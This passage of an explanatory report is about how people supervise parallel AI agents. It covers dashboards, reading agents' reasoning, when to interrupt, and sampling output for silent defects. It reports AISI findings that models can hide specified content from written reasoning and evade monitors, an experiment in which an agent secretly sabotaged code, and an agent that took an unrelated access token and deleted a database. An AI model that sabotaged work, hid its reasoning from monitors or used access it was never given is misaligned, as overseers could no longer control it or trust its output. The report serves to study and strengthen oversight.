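To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people as their oversight duties change, or assign those duties at random. The survey also found less fatigue where managers made time for questions about AI and where teams had built AI into shared ways of working, though well-run teams may be less tiring in general.

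### How developers keep track of parallel agents

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 rarely watched their agents live. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. The most common number was three at a time, reported by eight of the 14, and most people ran between two and four. The fan-out formula also gives three for agents that run for 12 minutes and then need six minutes of attention, but those times are invented, and nobody timed the developers' sessions.

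The interviewees estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running agents in parallel, 49% working with a single agent and only 6% without AI. They mostly started a second agent because they were tired of waiting for the first. One said that with five or six running, he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents to be extra work, and one could not remember what he had asked an agent to do by the time he returned to it.

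Long and colleagues grouped the ways in which these people coped into five practices:

| Practice | What the developers did | What the insurer's supervisor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Split the work into small tasks, prepared the context for each, and picked one to watch closely | Watch storm claims closely this week and look at burst pipes twice a day |
| Isolating | Divided the work so that agents did not touch each other's output | Let only one agent at a time change a claim record |
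| Logging | Kept written notes of decisions and results | Note why claim 2217 is on hold and who is finding out the date |
| Observing | Arranged the screen so that every agent was visible at a glance | Show all open claims in one place |
| Triaging | Decided which agent needed attention first | Answer the request that is holding up the most urgent payment |

Whether parallel work was worthwhile depended most on keeping the agents' work separate. One developer let agents work on overlapping parts of a project and then spent longer reconciling the results than doing the tasks in sequence would have taken. Eleven of the 14 developers split up the work to avoid this. Two others kept agents in separate projects, and one resolved conflicts afterwards.

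Half of the interviewees wrote logs, usually a plain text file for each task with the plan, what the agent had tried and what remained. Both the next agent and the person used these notes. Several people read them instead of the agent's output, which is far too long to follow. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an adult reads about five. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and three agents write about 19 to 26 times as fast.

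The improvised methods failed most at triage. Developers watched for agents that had finished, asked a question, hit an error, or taken unusually long. They most often missed the questions and errors, although these needed an immediate response. They would glance at a window and find that the agent had been waiting for some time. Ten people kept every agent in view, but even they often missed changes while concentrating on one agent.

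### The ParallelPilot trial

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool based on the five practices. It reads a list of tasks, works out which ones depend on each other or would change the same file, and proposes what order to run them in and how to divide them among agents. While the agents run, it keeps a full record of each session, a medium-length summary and a one-line status. A dashboard shows each task as a card that is blue while the agent works, blinks yellow when the agent needs a person, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. The developer clicks through to the agent's own window to answer a question.

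Sixteen developers from the same company tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (written requests for small changes) on one software project with the tool, and another 20 minutes to complete six on a second project without it. The researchers varied the order and which project was paired with the tool. Without ParallelPilot, participants could still open several agents, keep notes and ask an agent to help plan. In each project, two tickets required changes to the same file and another two had to be done in sequence, so poor planning would cause problems.

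| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help* | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents* | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control* | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
| Success in redirecting an agent* | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |

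*Participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

Throughput rose by 63% with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 participants preferred it to their usual setup. But they did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect an agent, and their trust in the agents' output barely changed. Four participants found the output easier to verify with ParallelPilot, three found it easier without, and nine saw no difference.

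ParallelPilot was designed to show people when an agent needed them, and it did that well. But people also need to understand the work to know what to tell the agent, and several participants thought the tool had weakened their understanding. Without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, which was tedious but refreshed their memory. One participant described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Another noticed a tendency to keep moving through the plan and ask fewer follow-up questions.

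This gap matters because someone still has to judge the extra output. Suppose a developer used to finish ten tickets a day and spent ten minutes reviewing each. With 63% more tickets, review takes about an hour longer, and the developer knows less about how the agents did the work. If nobody adds that hour, each ticket gets less scrutiny, yet the developer can reasonably feel in control because they answer every blinking card promptly. At the insurer, a dashboard could direct the supervisor to claim 2217 within seconds of the agent's question without helping them decide whether to pay.

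The trial could easily have missed a small improvement in control from ParallelPilot, because it had only 16 participants and they rated their own control without anyone measuring it. The 63% also calls for caution. The tasks were short and nobody had to review or merge the code, so the trial measured how fast people finished tickets, not how many defects they let through. The researchers only lightly checked that the changes were really there.

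The researchers also tested the whole package together, including a five-minute video about the five practices, which participants watched only before using the tool. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for instance by asking which tickets would change the same file. Some of the benefit may therefore come from knowing what to look for, which costs much less than new software.

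### What a useful display shows

Researchers in aviation and other fields use the term situation awareness for knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it is likely to do next. ParallelPilot helped mostly with the first of these. A supervisor can see that the policy-check agent is running but not realise that it has started approving claims it should refuse, or that a hundred payments will go out by evening as a result.

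At two in the afternoon, a display for the insurer might look like this:

| Item | On the screen |
|---|---|
| State | 247 claims finished, nine running, three waiting for a person |
| Waiting requests | Claim 2217: did the pipe burst before 1 March? Waiting 26 minutes, €2,550 on hold |
| Deviation from plan | No claims refused among the last 60; about six would be normal |
| Spending | €47,000 paid out in the past hour, against a limit of €60,000; AI cost per claim twice the usual |
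| Evidence | A link from every line to the claims, messages and actions behind it |

The state should distinguish work that an agent reports as finished from work that somebody has accepted. Long and colleagues do this in ParallelPilot, where a green card means the developer should inspect the result. Without this distinction, a supervisor might easily mistake 247 finished claims for 247 correct ones.

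The display should show each waiting request's question, how long it has been waiting and what is at stake. A supervisor who sees only that three requests are waiting can't tell which to open first. Claim 2217, for example, can safely wait because its payment is on hold.

The line about deviation is the most useful for finding mistakes that no agent has detected. ParallelPilot's alerts cover agents that have finished, failed, stalled or asked for help, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be enough. A pipeline that follows a wrong instruction quickly and without asking for help triggers only the "finished" alert.

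If the insurer normally refuses 10% of claims, the chance that 60 in a row all pass is 0.9⁶⁰, or about one in 560. Such a run is a good reason to open a few of the claims and check whether someone has changed the policy-check agent's instructions. But the display checks for these runs all day, and with 400 claims a day one will occur by chance about every three weeks. At 50 claims an hour, 60 claims also take 72 minutes to come through, so a rule like this limits the damage from a bad instruction but doesn't prevent it.

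Token use can reveal trouble early because a supervisor can measure it without judging the quality of the work. If the damage agent suddenly uses twice as many tokens per claim, it may be repeating itself or handling a batch of difficult claims. The supervisor has to look at the work to find out which.

That is why supervisors should be able to reach the evidence quickly. A summary written by another language model, as in ParallelPilot, may leave out the sentence that matters, and the supervisor needs the customer's own message to see that the pipe burst on 27 February. Long and colleagues conclude that tools should make it easy to return from the overview to the details, and that the right amount of detail depends on the task. A change to the structure of a database needs more detail than a corrected typo. A supervisor might also open a running claim now and then without any alert, to keep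 some of the familiarity that the participants lost, though nobody has tested whether that works.

People may not act on even a clear warning. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which an agent secretly sabotaged the code. Of these developers, 94% missed the sabotage, and when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code. Some said they hadn't thought much about the warning. Approval fatigue can affect warnings as well as permission prompts, so a display with 15 flashing items may protect the insurer less than one with three.

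### The limits of reading an agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and this can look like the best evidence on the screen of what they are doing. If the intake agent writes "no date of damage given, using the date of the message", a supervisor or an automatic monitor can catch the mistake before the policy check begins. Few people will read much of the reasoning live, but a second model can, and developers now often use one to review an agent's actions and reasoning.

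The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should catch ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight was likely to change, and AISI warned that some of the most useful methods could degrade. By December, AISI had tested new models to check this warning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

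One reason is that models need to write down less of their working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong student about six minutes, while the best recent model solved problems that would take about 40. A model that can do this may also interpret a clause in an insurance policy without leaving any steps for a supervisor to read, although mathematics problems are only a rough guide to claims work.

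Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do so over very long texts. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use. An insurer has little reason to suspect its intake agent of hiding anything. More likely, the agent had no need to write down the assumption that caused the mistake.

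Written reasoning is still useful when it reveals a problem, but the absence of visible problems is now weaker evidence that the work is sound. Suppose 14% of the insurer's claims contain a mistake, and the reasoning shows signs of a mistake in 60% of those claims and in none of the others. A claim with clean reasoning then has about a 6% chance of containing a mistake. If the reasoning shows signs in only 20% of the faulty claims, that chance rises to 11.5%, not much below the 14% chance for a claim whose reasoning nobody has read.

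A supervisor should therefore give more weight to what the agents did than to what they wrote about it. An ordinary program can record every file an agent opens and every transfer it requests, whatever the agent writes about them. If the record shows that the intake agent never opened the customer's photographs, that agent can't have compared their date with the one it entered, even if its reasoning sounds careful.

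## Deciding when to step in, and how

A supervisor may see something worrying in the record of agents' actions long before a run ends. Suppose the intake agent has entered a date for a storm claim without opening the photographs, and the damage agent is already pricing the roof. No checkpoint is due and no agent has asked for help. The supervisor doesn't know whether the date is wrong, but has to decide whether to interrupt the agents or let them carry on.

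### The intervention rule

Stepping in pays when

*q* × *G* > *K*,

where *q* is the chance that the run is going wrong, *G* the damage that stepping in would avert if it is, and *K* the cost of interrupting. If stepping in would save 60 minutes of rework and costs six, the supervisor should act once *q* is above 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. At that threshold, nine interruptions in ten turn out to be unnecessary and the supervisor still breaks even.

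*G* counts only the damage that the supervisor can prevent. If the correction works half the time, it saves 30 minutes on average and the threshold rises to 20%. Near the end of a run, most of the wasted work has already happened, so it is often better to let the agents finish and then correct the result. *K* includes the time the supervisor needs to work out what the agent was doing, and any harm from delaying other claims.

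The threshold for stepping in is much lower when the next step is irreversible. For example, the payment agent might be about to send €2,550 that the insurer probably couldn't recover. At €48 an hour, a six-minute interruption costs €4.80, so the threshold falls to about 0.2%, and almost any specific doubt is enough to justify interrupting. Without a specific doubt, the supervisor first has to find a mistake, and the earlier formula for checkpoints applies. The supervisor can often hold the payment while the other agents keep working, which reduces *K* further.

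### When waiting pays

Agents fix many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and ordinary desktop software. Two language models marked where each error began and whether the agent resolved it, and three researchers checked every label. The agents fixed 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. They fixed 55% of errors in the desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 33% in the web tasks, typically within three. A few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps.

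Suppose an error has a 30% chance of disappearing within two steps, roughly what the desktop figures imply, and interrupting takes six minutes of the supervisor's time. A supervisor who waits spends no time on the error if the agent recovers, but otherwise has to interrupt anyway and repair two more steps of work. If that repair takes one minute, a supervisor who waits spends an average of 0.7 × (6 + 1), or 4.9 minutes, so it is slightly better to wait. If the repair takes more than about two and a half minutes, it is better to interrupt immediately. The calculation ignores the effort of checking the agent again, and it doesn't apply if one of the two steps is hard to reverse, such as a bank transfer.

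Waiting also works only for errors that the agent has some chance of noticing. An agent that types into the wrong box sees that nothing happened, but an intake agent that records the wrong date sees a complete form with no sign of a mistake, so giving it more time won't help.

Recovering from one error doesn't mean that the run will succeed. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they fixed every error, but only 18% when they fixed some of them, about the same as when they fixed none. A supervisor who sees an agent fix one error still has reason to worry about any that remain. After fixing one error, agents fixed 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked, though some types of error may be easy to fix every time. The models in the study are now old, and current models may well recover more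 often, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66% of its desktop errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46%.

An automatic monitor must also balance acting early against gathering more evidence. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that uses only the run so far and has an error budget, which controls the trade-off between interrupting good runs and detecting bad ones. A person still has to set that budget, based on their judgment of *G* and *K*.

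### Interruptions that spoil good runs

Interrupting an agent takes time and may also divert one that was about to succeed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Intervention Paradox* by running the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model that predicted failure and interrupted the agent. The critic either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or warned it that the run was likely to fail.

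Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that interrupting rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*). In a pilot with a simulated household robot, interrupting rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled about 56% of successful ones. The threshold was therefore 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the critic helped, but the best clear gain in the full test was only 2.8 percentage points.

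The critic did much worse on tasks where agents usually succeeded. On a set of research questions, the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38.5% or lower, depending on the type of interruption. The critic was good at predicting failure, rating a failing case as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time, but the agents responded badly to the interruptions. All the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when an agent often had the right answer already. After an undo, the agent dropped that answer and began an unnecessary search.

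The insurer's supervisor could do better than this critic because a person can say what is wrong, but specific messages don't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with an explanation of the problem, one model's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54%, still below the 57% it reached without intervention. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The agents and the critic were fairly weak by current standards, so the size of these effects may not carry over to stronger ones.

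The supervisor can include this risk in *K*. If interrupting spoils one healthy run in five, and a spoiled run also takes 60 minutes to redo, the threshold in the first example rises from 10% to 25%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the numbers from a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, and leaving agents alone for the first two steps. Waiting two steps suits a search for information better than a pipeline that might make a payment in its second step.

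### Warning signs

A warning sign should raise *q* only to the extent that it is more common in bad runs than in good ones. About 14% of the insurer's claims contain a mistake. If a sign appears in 40% of those claims and 10% of the others, a claim with the sign has a 39% chance of containing a mistake. If the sign appears in 30% of the others, the chance is only 18%. With a threshold of 25%, the supervisor would act in the first case but not the second.

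| Sign | What the supervisor might see | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | The damage agent runs the same price search five times | The price list was briefly offline |
| A changed goal | The letter agent starts negotiating a settlement instead of explaining a refusal | The customer has sent new information |
| A skipped check | The policy-check agent approves cover without opening the contract | An earlier agent supplied the relevant clause |
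| Unexplained new credentials | The payment agent uses a login that nobody gave it | An administrator has replaced an expired login |
| Agreement without evidence | Three agents confirm a date, but none of them has opened the customer's message | A person has already confirmed the date |

An agent's use of new credentials deserves the fastest response, because it has few harmless explanations and the agent's next actions may fall outside the supervisor's limits. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had first taken an access token from an unrelated file. Repetition is much weaker evidence of a problem, since good agents also repeat steps to check their work. *AgentTether* (2026), an automatic system for supervising agents, treats repetition as a warning sign only when an agent repeatedly calls the same tool with identical arguments.

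*AgentTether* also checks for a changed goal by comparing the agent's current aim with its next action. It allows less difference when the action would destroy something than when the agent is only gathering information, and a language model confirms the high-risk cases. People can spot some changes without such a tool. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, a user asked the agent to edit a project's README file, and it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. A skipped check at the insurer is just as easy to spot because it leaves a gap in the record.

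Agreement among agents is easy to misread because it feels reassuring. If three agents copied a date from the same claim record, their agreement counts as one observation, so the supervisor should count how many agents checked the evidence themselves rather than how many agreed. Similarly, one unreadable photograph could cause two warning signs, repeated steps and a skipped check, and the supervisor would then learn little more from seeing both than from seeing one.

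People step in for other reasons too. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. The participants interrupted loops, premature actions and searches that ignored a requirement, such as a price limit. Some also stopped an agent as a precaution, before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo. Others realised only while watching that their request was incomplete, for example because they had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand. A better instruction fixes that problem, and in a pipeline it may need to apply to every other claim as well.

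### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest picture of what users do. The company examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

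Anthropic's preferred explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical account, in which users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but even experienced users left about 91% of turns alone.

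Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone is watching. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the shift may just reflect people learning to change the settings. A third possibility is that the people who reach 750 sessions were already different from those who give up after ten.

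The reasons people interrupt agents further weaken the evidence that they actively monitor them. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% had nothing to do with a mistake, because the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Someone can also interrupt a slow agent without having read any of its work.

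Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is compatible with the rise among experienced users, because the staff figure follows a workforce over time, while the other compares users with different amounts of experience. Judging whether people step in well would require knowing how many of the turns they left alone needed help, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

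Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People can therefore usually wait a moment before interrupting, at least in software, where they can test and reverse much of the work. The insurer sends hundreds of payments a day and can't wait as long.

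### Six ways to step in

A supervisor who decides to act should normally use the mildest response that will prevent the damage. *AgentTether* likewise chooses the least disruptive correction available.

| Response | When it suits | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | The doubt is vague and nothing irreversible is about to happen | The agent defends a mistake convincingly, or drops a correct answer |
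| Add information | An agent lacks a fact or has misunderstood one | Other agents keep working from the old version |
| Edit a message and rerun from there | One message clearly sent the run the wrong way | The rerun sends a second letter or payment |
| Undo | An action was wrong and is truly reversible | Good work that depended on it disappears too |
| Take over | The agent keeps failing, or the case needs a person's judgment | Other runs go unwatched, and the agent resumes without knowing what changed |
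| Stop everything | A fault is spreading or costing money and nobody knows the cause | Claims stay half finished, with some customers paid but not informed |

"Which document gives the date of the damage?" is a better question than "Are you sure?" It requires the agent to name a document the supervisor can open, and it doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. If the agent names the customer's message and the message gives the date as 27 February, the supervisor no longer needs to rely on the agent's explanation.

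Adding information can work well. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that automatically corrects coding agents at a company where thousands of developers use them. When an agent read through code by hand instead of using the review tool the user had requested, Wink added an instruction to use the tool, and the agent did. Agents recovered in 90% of conversations with one intervention and in about 80% of those that needed several. Engineers also had to step in less often. These results look much better than those of Vasudev and colleagues, possibly because the corrections pointed to a specific instruction that the agent had ignored. They also measure something different, since an agent can return to its instructions and still do the task badly.

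Changing an instruction midway is riskier. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on long web tasks in which the user added to the request, revised it or withdrew part of it during the run. Even capable agents often kept working from outdated assumptions or gave an answer that didn't fit the new request. Further messages from the user generally helped, but not reliably.

This problem is worse in a pipeline, where other agents may have already acted on the mistake. Suppose the supervisor tells the policy-check agent that a pipe burst on 27 February, not 9 March. The agent correctly withdraws its approval, but the payment agent already has the earlier approval and sends the money. To prevent this, the supervisor should pause every agent that has used the date, correct the claim record itself, and rerun the steps that depend on the date. The list of dependencies from the planning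 stage shows which steps those are. The orchestrator can also attach a version number to each record and reject any approval that refers to an old version.

In Guo and colleagues' study, one group of participants stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves. Another group stepped in earlier, made a short correction and handed the task back. The researchers grouped participants by when and how much they acted, so the grouping doesn't establish which approach gives better results. A short correction does leave a supervisor with several agents more time for the others. Before handing the task back, the supervisor should record what changed, because the agent may otherwise repeat or undo the change.

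Stopping everything doesn't always work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions, and that people struggle to oversee systems that act faster than they can. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene. A stop can still limit a slower loss. The insurer pays out about €45,000 an hour, so stopping ten minutes sooner holds back €7,500 in payments. The stop should work through the payment system and the orchestrator, so that it doesn't rely on the agents to stop themselves. It should also list the step each claim has reached, or the restart may pay some customers twice.

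### AGDebugger: editing a message and rerunning

Editing a message combines several of these responses. The supervisor returns every agent to an earlier point, changes what one agent told another, and lets the run continue from there. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for doing this. Before building it, the researchers interviewed five developers of multi-agent systems, who complained that they had to read 50 to 100 or more long messages to find a fault and then restart the whole run to test a fix.

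AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message. When a user edits a message, the tool restores the agents to the state saved before it and starts a new branch of the conversation, so the user can compare it with the original. The restoration is approximate. For example, a web-browsing agent returns to the same page and position, but the page may have changed.

Fourteen people from Microsoft tested AGDebugger on a team of five agents that consistently failed two research questions. One was how many at bats (turns as batter) a certain baseball player had in 1977. The failed runs contained 71 and 90 messages. In the first part of the study, six participants looked for errors, once with the full tool and once with a version that couldn't edit or rerun. They described the errors equally well with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full tool. They read for about ten of their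 15 minutes before making any edit.

The other eight participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, such as telling the web agent to sort a table before reading the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Participants rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, but only two of the eight reached the right answer.

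Both successful participants edited messages near the beginning. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the instructions for reading the table. An early edit can work better because the agents have less history that conflicts with it. Two successes are very little evidence for that, although it fits what a supervisor at the insurer would expect. Correcting the date before the policy check takes one edit, but correcting it after payment means repairing three agents' work and recovering the money.

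Participants' use of the tool also showed how much a supervisor needs to know about the agents. Some participants told the web agent to visit three sites, a reasonable request that failed because the agent could perform only one action at a time. None of them changed an agent's settings, and their comments suggested they were afraid of breaking something. Epperson and colleagues also point out that no tool can take back an email an agent has sent. A supervisor should therefore rerun a claim with payments and letters switched off until the result looks right.

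Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because a language model can respond differently each time. If 30% of retries would succeed without the edit, one success after it proves little. The supervisor would have to run both versions several times and compare the results.

### ReplayRCA: measuring whether an intervention helped

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) turned that comparison into a test of supervisors. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and send emails. Before each irreversible action, and before the agent declares the task finished, a supervisor sees the run so far and either lets the action proceed or replaces it with another. The supervisor can intervene only once per run and doesn't know whether the run will fail.

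To measure the effect of an intervention, the program restores the exact state before the replaced action, carries out the replacement and lets the same agent continue. It does this five times, then does the same with the agent's original action. The effect is the difference between the two success rates. This comparison excludes successes that the agent would have achieved on a second attempt without the intervention.

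All five supervisors were AI models. They each saw the same 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| AI supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
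| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

The net score averages the effect over all 87 runs and subtracts five points for every intervention. This penalty corresponds to *K*. Canale and Soulis varied it from zero to 20, and the supervisors' ranking stayed the same. The difference between the top two could easily be due to chance.

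Every supervisor intervened in nearly all the failing runs, but they differed in when and how they did it. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to act early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then read the right information and still repeat its mistake. The same model did 14.5 points better when it diagnosed those runs after they had failed.

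False alarms did almost no harm in Canale and Soulis's study, unlike the interruptions that Vasudev and colleagues tested. The choice of runs may explain part of the difference. Canale and Soulis kept only successful runs that succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted, so a false alarm was unlikely to make them fail. They also kept only failures that recovered on their own at most 20% of the time, which excludes most cases where waiting would have been the right choice.

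False alarms would matter more at the insurer, where most claims are sound. With 344 sound claims a day, GPT-6 Luna's rate would cause about 110 unnecessary interruptions and Gemini's about 28. At six minutes each, Luna's would take 11 hours of work a day and Gemini's less than three. These figures are rough, because Gemini's two false alarms in 25 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 25%.

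The results don't show how well people would do. A model can read a long record before every decision without getting tired. Each of the five supervisors faced between 746 and 964 decisions, which would take a person 12 to 16 hours at one minute per decision. A study with human supervisors would therefore have to divide the runs among many participants, and several people would have to judge each run so that participants given easy cases didn't seem more skilled than they were.

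The study would also need a realistic share of failures, because participants who rarely see one may stop looking. At the insurer's 14% failure rate, 62 failing runs would come with about 380 sound ones. Participants should know the work, supervise several runs at once, and be able to ask questions or add information as well as replace an action. The researchers would have to time each interruption instead of assuming a five-point penalty, and compare the first hour with the last. The replays could stay automatic. An insurer could try a small version on a copy of its own pipeline, using past claims with known outcomes and no connection to the bank.

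## Checking the results and tracing errors to their source

A supervisor has no reason to interrupt a run that looks fine, and many bad runs look fine to the end. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents working on software, computer tasks and science. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer runs, the last step looked correct. A silent defect is an error that leaves no warning, failed test or other visible sign in the finished work. At the insurer, someone has to look for such defects among 400 finished claims a day.

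### How many claims to check

Suppose that 3% of finished claims, or 12 a day, are still wrong after every checkpoint and verifier. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22,

so the supervisor would see a perfect sample on more than one day in five. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong claim, the sample has to contain 99.

A supervisor who checks 50 claims and finds no errors could therefore still be missing many. If almost 6% of claims were wrong, about 23 a day, a sample of 50 would still have a 5% chance of containing no errors. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the supervisor would need to check 299 claims and find no errors.

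Tracing a claim from the customer's message to the payment takes about 20 minutes. The supervisor has two hours a day left after handling escalations, enough to check six claims, so checking 99 would take 17 working days. By then the agents would have finished 6,800 claims, about 200 of them wrong. One person checking a random sample can estimate the long-run error rate but will catch very few of the errors.

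### Random and weighted samples

The supervisor can catch more by checking the claims where mistakes are likely or expensive. Suppose 40 of the day's claims are large or unusual, and four of these are wrong, costing €3,000 each. Among the other 360, eight are wrong, costing €300 each.

| Sample of 50 claims | Wrong claims in the sample, on average | Losses they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | €1,800 |
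| 30 large or unusual, 20 ordinary | 3.4 | €9,100 |
| 40 large or unusual, 10 ordinary | 4.2 | €12,100 |

The weighted samples are much better at finding losses but worse at measuring the error rate. Three wrong claims in the second sample would give an estimated error rate of 6%, twice the true rate. To correct for this, the supervisor counts each sampled claim as the number of claims it represents, which is 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33, for a large claim and 360 ÷ 20, or 18, for an ordinary one. Three wrong large claims then give an estimate of four wrong claims in 400, or 1%. One additional wrong claim, if ordinary, raises the estimate to 22, or 5.5%. Because one claim can change the estimate this much, the supervisor should collect many days of data before acting on it.

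The random part of the sample is also the best protection against errors nobody expected. If a new instruction causes errors in small theft claims, a sample of only large payments will miss them. An ordinary program should select the random part, because people tend to choose convenient cases.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, watched people move towards weighted sampling. Twelve experienced graders of programming or psychology tests had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, which all four groups later called inefficient. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI but slipped back into old grading habits because the answers were laid out like an exam.

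After reflection, the graders preferred to check answers with no points or full points, unusual answers, and borderline cases where a mistake could make a student fail. They also discussed choosing whatever was easiest or most fun to check. When they designed their own interfaces, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test because with it they were tempted to grade everything again. The researchers didn't count how many errors each approach found, so the graders' preferences don't show which one works better. A former claims handler will probably also be tempted to redo the work. Redoing a few claims before looking at the agents' answers would at least give independent results to compare.

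The graders' choice of which answers to check also determined which mistakes they could correct. One grader felt bad checking answers with full marks, because any correction could only lower the score. Another looked for students the AI had failed unfairly and found the work more satisfying. The insurer faces a similar choice. If it samples claims by the amount paid, it will find overpayments but no wrongly refused claims, so the sample should include some of the roughly 40 claims the agents refuse each day.

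### How often people find silent defects

The sampling arithmetic assumes that a person who checks a wrong claim will recognise that it is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in programming. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a blatant defect and one had a silent defect. The function with the blatant defect failed the supplied tests and included a comment explaining the problem. The one with the silent defect passed the tests but broke a written requirement. The researchers told all participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

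Participants readily spotted the blatant defects, though the researchers don't report how many they fixed. They resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects.

| Group or situation | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 39% |
| Beginners in Python (6 people) | 16.7% |
| Intermediate programmers (23) | 39.1% |
| Advanced programmers (7) | 57.1% |
| First round | 27.8% |
| Second round | 51.4% |
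| Hardest defect to find | 8% |
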